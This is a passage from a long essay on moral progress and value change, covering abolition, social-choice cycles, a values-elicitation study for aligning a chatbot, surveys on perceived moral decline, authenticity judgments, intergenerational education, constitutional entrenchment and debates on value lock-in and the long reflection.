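The bias Anderson has in mind comes from power. People who profit from an injustice tend to misjudge its victims, and they seldom have to answer to them as equals. Thinking harder won't necessarily help, because a clever slaveholder can use his intelligence to make excuses for slavery. Anderson therefore emphasises *contention*, in which people press their claims through action as well as argument. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) reports her finding that settling the question of slavery took many years and many kinds of people, not just white philosophers debating it.

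British abolitionists and enslaved people contended in several ways:

- *Petitions.* In 1792, nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, although most of them couldn't vote. Members of Parliament had to respond to people whose income didn't depend on the trade.
- *Boycotts.* Families who refused to buy slave-grown sugar made their neighbours think about their own part in slavery.
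- *Testimony.* Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789. Readers who believed that Africans couldn't reason had to explain how one of them had out-argued them in print.
- *Resistance.* In Jamaica in 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people went on strike for wages, and the strike became a rising. It was hard to maintain afterwards that they were content, and Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833.

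Each of these exposed the powerful to evidence or people they had been able to ignore. Emancipation then tested many planters' predictions that freed people would massacre their former owners or refuse to work. In August 1834, most colonies moved their slaves into a compulsory "apprenticeship", but Antigua freed everyone at once, and no massacre followed. The other colonies gave up apprenticeship in 1838.

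People disagreed about how to interpret the results. Planters called emancipation a failure because Jamaica's sugar exports fell by about half over the following years. But many of the freed people had left the plantations to farm for themselves, which was part of what they had wanted from freedom. If only planters had judged the experiment, it would not have corrected their bias. Anderson argues that experiments in living correct moral biases more reliably when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. She also argues that the freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped how others came to understand freedom.

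She has a good case for calling this learning. The rules she relies on are that people judge badly when they profit from the answer, that those affected know things others don't, and that predictions can fail. None of these is about slavery, so someone with no opinion about it could accept them all. Self-interest alone also doesn't explain why the British turned against slavery, if Drescher is right that it was still profitable when they did.

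But one success doesn't show that the method is reliable. Historians choose abolition because everybody already agrees about it. LSE's *Moral Progress* notes that the philosophical literature tends to look back at cases like abolition and universal suffrage. Bad causes can also use contention. American campaigners for Prohibition petitioned and marched too, and they won. Anderson's second method helps here, because Prohibition was an experiment in living. Millions of people took part in it, judged it, and repealed it after thirteen years. But animals can't petition or interpret an experiment, so her methods give less guidance on how people should treat them.

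The evidence from Antigua wouldn't have moved Harris either. It refutes the claim that freed people would massacre their neighbours, but he would have objected to living as their equal however peaceful they were. Anderson's methods can refute the factual claims that people use to excuse a value, and many people gave up slavery when they lost those excuses, but someone may hold the value without them.

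### When majorities go round in a circle

If we include everyone affected and they still disagree, we could call a change an improvement when most of them prefer it. For example, a slave colony might have three groups of equal size and three possible trajectories. It could free all its slaves immediately and come to accept them as equals, do both gradually over a generation, or keep slavery and the values that support it.

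| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | Immediate | Gradual | Slavery |
| Planters | Slavery | Immediate | Gradual |
| Cautious reformers | Gradual | Slavery | Immediate |

The planters would rather take compensation and leave than spend thirty years under government inspectors. The reformers fear disorder so much that they would rather keep slavery than end it overnight. The groups' preferences therefore form a cycle, like the earlier one over same-sex marriage. Two of the three groups prefer immediate to gradual emancipation, two prefer gradual emancipation to slavery, and two prefer slavery to immediate emancipation. If "better" means "what most people prefer", every option is worse than one of the others.

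The order of voting would then decide the colony's future. If the colony first chooses between the two kinds of emancipation and then compares the winner with slavery, slavery wins. If it first compares gradual emancipation with slavery and then compares the winner with immediate emancipation, immediate emancipation wins. Whoever sets the agenda can obtain any of the three results, even though each vote is fair.

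In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society. He required that society prefer one option to another whenever everybody does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements make one person a dictator.

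No cycle could arise if everyone arranged the options on a line from slavery through gradual to immediate emancipation, and liked options less the further they were from their favourite. The planters in the table break this pattern by putting the middle option last. If they ranked it second, gradual emancipation would beat both of the others. But it would win because it is in the middle, which does not prove that it is the best way to treat enslaved people.

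### The excluded, the dead and the unborn

Leaving people out can also remove the cycle. Suppose that, as in real colonies, the enslaved people have no vote. The planters and reformers disagree about gradual emancipation, but both prefer slavery to immediate emancipation. The vote against freeing everyone at once is then unanimous, but only because the people with the most at stake are excluded. They should count because the change happens to them and because, on Anderson's account, the others judge worse without them.

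It's less clear how to count the dead. Demographers estimate that well over a hundred billion people have died, more than twelve for each person now alive. If each had a vote based on the values they held, the living could hardly change anything. The dead also can't hear new arguments, and a medieval farmer might have thought differently about religious tolerance if he had seen it work. The dead may still have some claim on us, for instance if we promised to look after something they made. But in judging whether a change is an improvement, their values seem more useful as evidence than as votes, because people who have forgotten what their grandparents valued about village life can't tell whether they lost anything by leaving it.

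Future people can't hear our arguments either, and their values depend on what we choose. Suppose that 90% of our descendants will approve of whichever of two trajectories we take, because they will grow up on it. Counting their votes then favours whichever one we choose. This is Harman's problem again, in which a person will be glad of whichever decision she makes. We can still count interests that future people will have on either trajectory, such as health and the ability to reconsider our decisions, without knowing what they will think of the trajectories themselves.

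### Asking people which changes are gains

Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that a society needs more information than its members' rankings. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect such information to find values that could guide an AI chatbot and that the public would accept. They asked people whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, rather than asking them to vote for values. The idea comes partly from Taylor.

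They recruited 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a pregnancy she may want to end, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The rest of the procedure went as follows:

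1. An AI model, GPT-4, interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she answered with a slogan, it asked about choices she had made herself and what she had paid attention to. It then wrote a *values card* describing what mattered to her, which she could correct. The software merged cards that expressed the same value.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another and explains what she had misunderstood. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, with the options yes, no and not sure.
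3. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation. They called the resulting network a *moral graph*.

Participants agreed that a parent becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Both values aim at a child's sense of achievement, and the story presents curiosity as the better way to reach it. Participants saw no such gain in wisdom from moving between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family life, which matter in different ways.

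The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers left out its only cycle, a small one, and ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web search that gives a value more credit if the values pointing to it have credit themselves. "Informed Autonomy", the value that people who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in this ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. The researchers take this as some evidence that their method can find expertise without deciding beforehand who the experts are.

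When Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own values had ended up, 89% thought the position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also describe the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think their value's position is fair and still prefer it to the winner.

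The shortage of cycles is encouraging, but 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of them, so few direct comparisons could contradict each other. The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to the storytelling, and the researchers accept that the model's biases could have affected the result. Based on Taylor's test, they could check this by giving other participants a story that runs the opposite way, from curiosity to discipline, and asking whether that is also a gain.

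The interviews may also have removed some real disagreement. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. GPT-4 eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She approved of it for Christians but said twice that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. After the chatbot told her that the card concerned only her own interactions with it, she agreed to it "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot recorded it. The card left out her objection to other religions and so reflected only what she shared with their believers.

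Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China, and they haven't shown that people would like a chatbot trained on the graph. They also expect the method to fail on questions where one side can gain only at the other's expense. Such questions should show up as cycles, and for these they suggest giving people different models or deciding by a procedure such as voting. The planters and the people they enslaved would have faced such a question, but in that colony voting produced the cycle.

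## What people say they want

Klingefjord and colleagues asked Americans which changes in values would make a person wiser. Other researchers have asked people about changes in their own values, their children's and their country's. Their surveys cover three things that are easy to confuse: how people think values are changing, how they want values to change, and which ways of changing values they accept. A woman may think young people are losing their faith, wish they weren't, and still object if a school tried to convert them.

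### A decline that is always under way

In Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* (2026), 80% of Americans said the country's moral values were getting worse and 15% said they were getting better. A record 56% rated them as poor. The answers depend heavily on who is president. The share of Republicans who saw values getting worse fell from 97% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, then rose to 67% in 2026. A country's values can't change that fast, so much of the swing probably reflects how people feel about those in power. But at least 64% of Americans saw a decline in every poll in the full results from Gallup (2026), which go back to 2002.

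*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions, put to Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether people's morality had changed. On 84% of them, a majority said it had got worse, and the share of people who said so didn't rise or fall over time. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result. In a further experiment, Americans blamed the decline both on individuals getting worse as they aged and on new generations being worse than older ones.

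If morality had been declining for so long, people should also have described those around them less and less favourably. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about the present that surveys asked nearly 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Most were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue or been mugged. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. These are reports of behaviour rather than observations of it, and Mastroianni and Gilbert don't call them definitive, but a steep decline should have shown up in them.

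They suggest that people hear more about strangers who behave badly than about those who behave well, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the past. This would explain why participants thought that people they had known since 2005 had become kinder and more honest. It would also explain why participants of all ages thought the decline began around the time they were born. On a seven-point scale, they rated people in the year of their own birth at 5.13, people twenty years earlier at 5.14, and people in 2021 at 4.27. These results fit the explanation, but other causes could also produce them.

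Under Schwitzgebel's random walk, people should make the opposite mistake and see improvement, because they judge the past by its resemblance to the present. This prediction is compatible with Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding if the prediction concerns values and the finding concerns conduct. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked mainly how kind, honest, nice and good people are, and a society can become less honest while valuing honesty as much as ever. When surveys asked about particular changes in whom Americans respect, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had got better, and 50% said the same of the treatment of gay people. Many people also seem to think of conduct when a pollster mentions moral values. When Gallup asked in 2022 for the most important problem with moral values, the most common answer was about consideration for others rather than a disputed social issue.

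So the 80% haven't rejected the direction their society's values are taking. In 2015, 76% of Americans wanted their government to give high priority to the country's "moral breakdown". If a government took this as a request to bring back older values, it might undo changes that many of the same people approve of, while trying to reverse a decline in kindness that probably never happened.

### Whether people foresee their own change

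To have a useful preference about your future values, you need some idea of how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages expect to change much less than they will. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated the personal importance of ten values, such as security, success and hedonism. They were then randomly assigned to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years.

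The researchers compared how much change people expected over the next decade of their lives with how much people ten years older remembered over the same decade, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The older people remembered more change than the younger people expected. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50, and it was wider for values than for personality or everyday preferences such as favourite foods.

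Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, points out that nobody followed the participants to see how much they changed. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly check this for personality, using a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' two sets of scores had a similarity of 0.52. For the French participants, the similarity was 0.51 between present and remembered scores and 0.65 between present and predicted scores. The French participants therefore remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, although the two surveys used different questionnaires. Quoidbach and colleagues had no such check for values. The long-running panels found only small lasting changes in adults' views, which suggests that people's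 predictions about their values may have been more accurate than their memories.

Jarrett's other main objection is that people may know they will change without knowing in which direction. Let $X$ be the change in how highly a woman rates security over ten years, and suppose she thinks it equally likely that her rating will rise by two points or fall by two. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, so the study records a predicted change of zero, although she is sure that she will change. Ten years later she knows which way it went and reports a change of two points. In general,

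$$\bigl|E[X]\bigr| \le E\,|X|,$$

where the left side is the size of the change she predicts on average and the right side is the average size of the change she will undergo. A gap can therefore appear even if nobody is under an illusion.

Berreby reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a similar objection to the study of everyday preferences, which asked about five things, including music, food and hobbies. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of changing. "The same" is then the best answer to every question, but the chance that at least one will change is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The supplement to the original paper gives this objection some support. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to "same" or "different". On the full scale, which let people express doubt, the effect was about a third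 as large (a coefficient of −0.06 instead of −0.19).

Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten. This question avoids the problem of direction, and people still predicted less change than they remembered. So people probably underestimate how much they will change in general, but the evidence that they underestimate changes in their values is weak. If they do underestimate changes in their values, many will treat a question about how those values should change as if it were about other people.

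### What people want for their own values

Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating content and structure aspects of the self*, compared how people see their values with how they see their traits, such as being shy or disorganised. In studies of 337 students, participants' actual and ideal values differed less than their actual and ideal traits. In an experiment with 80 students, participants also saw values as harder to change than traits. A study of 99 high-school students found that their values predicted the wish to change their traits, but their traits didn't predict the wish to change their values. For example, a student who values achievement may want to be more disciplined.

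We would expect this if people use their values to judge the rest of themselves. In Kovařík's terms, most people score their own value system at or near the top. Goetz would expect no gap, since he thought anyone who judged other values superior would already hold them. The students did report a gap, so some of them seem to resemble the admirers of Sparta. Bardi and Goodwin, in *Dual Route to value change*, also allow for such wishes. They describe values as central to the self and therefore likely to resist change, but also as partly chosen, because people may decide how important a value is to them.

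The abstract *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* reports a similar pattern for moral character. In the study, 800 people rated their own traits and how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well rated those people's traits and how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for people's current levels of each trait, so already being honest enough doesn't seem to fully explain it. People's wishes to improve morally also matched their shortcomings less closely than their wishes to change other traits did.

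These findings are about the direction of change. A student who sees no gap between her values and her ideals may still, like Christiano, want her values to change if long reflection leads her elsewhere, and someone who sees a large gap may refuse to take a pill to close it. A researcher who asks only "How much would you like to change?" can't tell these people apart.

### What they want for their children and their country

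Parents care much more about their children holding some values than others. *Parenting in America Today* (Minkin and Horowitz, 2023) reports a survey of 3,757 American parents in the autumn of 2022. Of these parents, 94% said it was extremely or very important to them that their children grow up to be honest and ethical, and 80% said the same about their children accepting people who are different from them. Only 35% said this about their children sharing their religious beliefs, and 16% about their children sharing their political beliefs.

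The 94% probably disagree a good deal about what being ethical means, since a devout parent and an atheist may have different things in mind. The wish to pass on a religion also varies widely. Among white evangelical Protestant parents, 70% said it was extremely or very important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with only 8% of parents with no religion. If we used these figures in Bisin and Verdier's model for how much each group minds its children believing something else, a population made up of the two groups would settle at about 90% evangelical. But the share of Americans with no religion has grown for decades. Parents' wishes are only one influence on what their children come to believe, and the model leaves out adults who lose their faith.

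Parents were also divided, with 43% trying to raise their children similarly to how they were raised and 44% trying to raise them differently. According to Deseret News, the first group mostly spoke of values and beliefs that mattered to their family, while the second mostly spoke of love and their relationship with their children. The second group may want to change how they pass on their values more than the values themselves.

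To find out what people want for a whole society, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, asked them to imagine the year 2050. In eight small studies with 595 participants in all, people pictured a society that had limited climate change, relaxed its abortion laws or legalised marijuana, or in which a particular religious group had become more powerful. They then rated how this society would differ from today's in four respects:

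- *Dysfunction*, such as crime and inequality.
- *Development*, such as education and technology.
- *Character*, meaning how warm, competent and moral people would be.
- *Values*, such as how much people would care about tradition and security, or about the welfare of others.

Bain and colleagues then compared these ratings with whether participants supported the change now. When they controlled for the other expectations, only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was linked to support in every setting. For example, participants who thought that legal marijuana would make people kinder tended to favour it, while their expectations about crime or tradition did not consistently help predict their support. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about how people would treat each other in 2050 than about which values would prevail.

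Causation could also run the other way, because someone who already wants marijuana legalised may find it easy to imagine a society that has done so as friendly. Participants also took the change as given, and nobody asked whether they would still have wanted it if it had come about through a court ruling, a long campaign or propaganda.

### Seeing the true self in changes we like

Many people would say that a change is acceptable if it expresses who a person really is. In 2014, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published experiments in which participants read about someone unlike themselves whose behaviour had changed, and judged whether the change came from that person's true self. Participants were more likely to say it did if the person had become morally better rather than worse. Most readers of *A Christmas Carol* similarly feel that Scrooge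 was generous deep down all along.

In another of their experiments, the answers depended on the participants' politics. Liberals saw the true self more in changes that fitted liberal values, and conservatives saw it more in changes that fitted conservative ones. Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans and confirmed both results. They measured the effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the others are set aside:

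| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change was morally good or bad (rating scale) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whether the change fitted the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The second effect was small and uncertain in the original but large in the repeat. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) describes the same tendency in other judgements. Whether participants think a person values something, or is happy, seems to depend on whether they approve of what she does.

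A defender of the true self could reply that people are good at heart, so a change for the better is more authentic. But when a man leaves a conservative church to live with another man, a liberal may say he has finally become himself, while a conservative may say he has lost his way. They can't both be right, and each is probably judging whether the change was good rather than whether it was authentic.

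This weakens any test that relies on our sense of what is authentic. Yudkowsky's Fred wants to kill Steve but wishes he didn't hate anyone, and it seems obvious that the hatred isn't the real Fred. Yudkowsky's rule is to discount a feeling that the person wishes he didn't have. But suppose a gangster pities his victims and wishes he didn't, because he admires ruthless men. By the same rule, we should discount his pity, yet most of us would call it the best and truest part of him. Our confidence about Fred therefore doesn't come from the rule, or we would be equally confident about the gangster.

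Our approval of the result is less likely to affect how we answer Christman's question, whether the person would have resisted, because it concerns her own attitudes. But someone else often has to answer it for her, such as a doctor, a judge or a historian, and that person's approval of the result can influence the answer. This is less of a problem with Ammann's comparison of Daniel and Elsa. Both end up loving jazz, so a reader who accepts Daniel's change and rejects Elsa's can't be reacting to the result. The example of the woman who took an antidepressant because she wished she still cared about her friends doesn't rule out that reaction. We could imagine another woman who cares about her friends, finds it a burden, and takes a drug to stop caring. She also chose the change and could reverse it. Anyone who accepts the first woman's treatment but not the second's should admit that the result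 matters to them, or point to some difference in the process.

### What a survey of acceptable change would have to ask

In May 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether the federal government should be involved in promoting moral values, which is one way of changing them. Half said no, and 45% said yes, down from 60% in 1996. Among Democrats, support fell from 58% under Bill Clinton to 43% under George W. Bush and 29% under Trump, which suggests that many were thinking about who would do the promoting. But partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because about six in ten Republicans were in favour each time, including under Clinton.

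Gallup didn't specify which values the government would promote, or how. "Promoting" could mean a school lesson on honesty or a ban on divorce. Three percent of respondents volunteered that their answer depended on the values, and more might have said so if Gallup had offered that option.

None of the surveys and experiments described here asks people directly which processes of value change they accept. To find out, a researcher could do for social change what Ammann did for jazz, and vary the process and the result separately. Each participant would read about a town whose people came to hold a new value, with chance deciding how it happened and whether the new value was one that the participant shared. Suppose that these percentages found the change acceptable:

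| | Participant shares the new value | Participant rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 90% | 70% |
| Hidden persuasion | 50% | 10% |

Here the process changes acceptance by 50 points on average (80% against 30%), and the result changes it by 30 (70% against 40%). If people judged only the process, the two columns would match. Sharing the value adds 20 points to acceptance of discussion but 40 to acceptance of hidden persuasion, so these imaginary participants excuse manipulation more readily when they like the result.

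The survey would need to include processes that people rarely think of as changing values, such as growing wealth, the deaths of older generations and the choices of a recommender system. It could also describe real interventions. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to make some of 142 students care more about helping others, while the rest did exercises about flexibility. The exercises about helping had students persuade themselves by argument, but also used priming, which works through cues that people needn't notice. Many people would approve of the aim, so researchers could learn more by asking some respondents about the same exercises with a different aim, such as making students care more about power, and asking others whether the students should have been able to stop halfway.

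Participants should also have to choose between process and result when the two conflict. Ammann would refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful, and Roberts thought that supporters of same-sex marriage had lost something by winning in court. A survey could ask people to rank "my side wins by a ruling", "my side wins by persuasion" and "nothing changes", and then to rank the same outcomes with their opponents winning. Someone who accepts a ruling only when it favours their side cares about which values prevail. If they would still rather wait thirty years for persuasion to work, they also care about how values change.

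## How far one generation may shape the values of the next

Researchers cannot survey the people whose values are most open to influence, because they are infants or haven't been born. Every generation still influences those values through its schools, its laws and the conduct it praises. Philosophers, drafters of constitutions and, more recently, researchers on advanced AI have disagreed about how far this influence may go and whether a generation may try to make it permanent.

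### Wanting what we value to last

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine learning that you will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that most of us would be appalled, and that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem far less worth doing. Part of his explanation is that valuing something includes wanting it to last. We would be puzzled, for example, by a woman who said she treasured her people's songs but didn't mind if everyone forgot them after she died.

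Songs, languages and religions, unlike mountains, survive only while somebody cares about them, so anyone who values them has to want other people to value them later. Scheffler thinks traditions serve partly to carry what people value beyond a single lifetime.

His argument gives each generation a reason to pass on its values, but it leaves open how closely the next generation must follow them. One composer may hope that people will always make music, and be delighted if it turns into something she wouldn't recognise. Another may want orchestras to play his symphonies exactly as he wrote them for ever. Both want what they value to last, but even if their wishes are reasonable, neither is entitled to force anything on people who don't share them.

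### Whether to be glad that our ancestors failed

The usual reply to the case for preservation appeals to reciprocity, arguing that since we are glad medieval bishops and colonial governors couldn't fix their values for us, we shouldn't fix ours for our descendants. Thomas Paine condemned the vanity of "governing beyond the grave" in 1791, and the French constitution of 1793, which never took effect, declared that one generation can't subject later ones to its laws.

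But our gladness may be only retrospective endorsement, because we judge by values that history has given us, as we do with Britain's turn against slavery. If the bishops had succeeded, we would probably be glad of that instead. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises this problem about modern values in general.

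Whether we are glad also depends on which values our ancestors tried to fix. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. Four years later, Congress approved the amendment that abolished slavery, and enough states ratified it. Most Americans are glad that the first attempt to bind them failed and the second succeeded.

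Some of the gladness is better justified. Seventeenth-century judges hanged women as witches because they believed that witches harmed their neighbours. If they had come to believe the truth about witchcraft, they could have agreed, by their own values, that later generations were right to drop the laws against it. Any generation can expect to have made such mistakes without knowing which they are, so it has a reason to let its successors correct them.

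The reciprocity argument can also do without gladness. Suppose that there are $n$ generations, that each gains $a$ from being free to revise what it inherits, and that a generation gains $b$ by fixing its values for all who follow. If the rules allow this, the first generation gets $a + b$ and the others get nothing. If the rules forbid it, every generation gets $a$. Someone who didn't know which generation she would belong to should prefer the ban if

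$$a > \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad b < (n-1)\,a.$$

With ten generations, fixing values forever would have to be worth more than nine times as much as being free to revise them. We can't measure $a$ by how much people would complain without that freedom, since the first generation might have taught them not to want it. Someone certain that her values are right will think $a$ is small because she sees nothing to revise, but nearly every earlier generation included people who were just as certain.

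### Teaching children without closing the question

The political theorist Amy Gutmann tried to reconcile passing values on with leaving people free to revise them. In *Democratic Education* (1987), she considered giving control of children's education to the state (as Plato wanted), to parents, or to professionals who would keep children's options open. She thought all three had some claim but none had a decisive one, so citizens should share the authority and argue about how to use it. She called this *conscious social reproduction*, in which citizens deliberately shape the education that will form future citizens' values, rather than leaving it to habit or, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, to whichever parents try hardest.

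Gutmann set two limits on what citizens may do:

- *Nonrepression.* Neither the state nor any group within it may use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ideas of a good life and a good society.
- *Nondiscrimination.* They may not exclude any educable child from an education that prepares people to take part in that deliberation.

Nonrepression allows schools to teach many values, including honesty and tolerance, which people need in order to deliberate together. A school may also encourage children to admire their country's founders, but it may not remove every book that criticises them. Without nondiscrimination, a society could apply nonrepression only to boys and keep girls from learning enough to question anything.

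Gutmann's limits apply to majorities as well as minorities. A majority that taught children never to question its values would use its power over education to deprive the next generation of the same power. The limits therefore let each generation influence the next as long as the next can influence the one after it.

Parents who don't want their children to deliberate about everything have reason to object to Gutmann's principle of nonrepression. In the 1980s, some Christian parents in Hawkins County, Tennessee, sued over schoolbooks that exposed their children to other outlooks. One passage they disliked showed a boy cooking while a girl read to him. They lost on appeal in 1987, when the court held that reading about a view isn't the same as having to accept it. Gutmann's principle supports that decision, but the parents were right that exposure can change a child's values. She thinks a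 democracy may insist on deliberation because citizens who can't deliberate can't share in governing, and she doesn't claim that this position is neutral.

### How constitutions ration change

Constitutions mostly fix laws and procedures rather than values, but they can make it harder for people to act on new values. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He therefore concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

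Madison replied the following February. He argued that a government that expired so often would never gain the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would stir up factions and might leave the country with no government. People would also hesitate to buy property when the laws protecting it were about to lapse. Some debts benefit later generations, such as those that pay for lasting improvements or a war of independence. If people hadn't repealed a law, we could assume they tacitly consented to it. Without some such assumption, he thought, even majority rule would need the agreement of every new citizen.

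Jefferson had anticipated the last point. He said that a power to repeal isn't equivalent to an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from getting its way. Tacit consent is therefore better evidence of approval where repeal is easy. It is poor evidence in the United States today, where 38 of the 50 states must ratify a constitutional amendment, so the 13 least populous, with less than 5% of the population, can block one.

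Sweden's parliament amends the constitution by approving the same text twice, with a general election in between. Such a delay works differently from a supermajority. Suppose that support for a change swings from year to year around its usual level, with a standard deviation of five points. If the two votes are far enough apart for the swings to be independent, the change would pass about this often:

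| Usual support | One vote, simple majority | Two votes, simple majority | One vote, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 2.5% | Almost never |
| 55% | 84% | 71% | 1% |

The delay stops most changes that have majority support only because of a passing mood, but it usually lets lasting ones through. The two-thirds rule stops both. The difference matters because many changes in people's survey answers don't last, as Kiley and Vaisey found. A generation worried about its successors' impulses could therefore rely on delays, but one worried about their considered judgements would want supermajorities and would find them harder to justify.

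Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity and democracy in this way. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found unamendable provisions in 212 of 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015. Such provisions appeared in 17% of the constitutions adopted before 1945 and in more than half of those adopted from 1989 onwards.

Even these clauses can fail. Honduras made its ban on re-electing presidents unamendable in 1982, but its Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term two years later. People can also replace a whole constitution, which the Basic Law provides for. An unamendable clause is easiest to defend when, like a guarantee of free elections, it protects people's ability to change everything else, and it then resembles nonrepression. This defence does not cover a clause that protects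 an official religion.

### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, in which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. Rulers have often attempted this. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars of southern France in 1209. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but later popes couldn't prevent the Reformation.

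Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, explains why later attempts might last. Rulers die, they can't determine their successors' values precisely, and inventions, rebellions or foreign rivals upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work at least as well as people, might remove all these obstacles. A dominant government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, keep copies in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. This would require engineers to set an AI's goals reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do.

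The essay uses a definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before then, but will almost certainly end up with values from a much smaller set afterwards. A society's values can therefore keep changing after lock-in, as long as they stay within that set.

A government need not secure its position for ever at the outset. It might hold power for ten years and use them to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose that the government has a 10% risk of losing control in the first period, and that it halves the risk for each later one. Its chance of never losing control is

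$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 0.81.$$

If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the chance would fall to 35% after ten periods and go on falling towards zero.

A dictatorship that could design its citizens' preferences would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of it, whereas most people picture the subjects of a dictatorship as secretly hating it. Looking back, these citizens would also fully endorse how their values had been shaped. The same technology could stop values from changing even without a dictator. Much of the change in societies' values has come from new generations replacing old ones, and societies would lose this source of change if parents could choose their children's moral views or if nobody died.

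### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He and MacAskill call this second stage the *long reflection*. Ord compares the two stages to writing a constitution for humanity, with our safety written in first and the rest completed during the long reflection.

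MacAskill sees a paradox in keeping people from locking in their values, because we would have to lock in something ourselves, such as free speech, free movement and a ban on seizing power. Gutmann's principle of nonrepression has the same structure. We can live with this paradox if what we lock in leaves people freer to change everything else, but the people who guard the arrangement have to be trustworthy.

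In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one version of *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Existential risk would probably be very low in such a state, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions by careful reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that almost nobody has described a good future after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. Yet MacAskill doesn't want to fill the gap with a detailed utopia. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that trying to lock in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors we can't yet see.

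### Whether good futures need agreement

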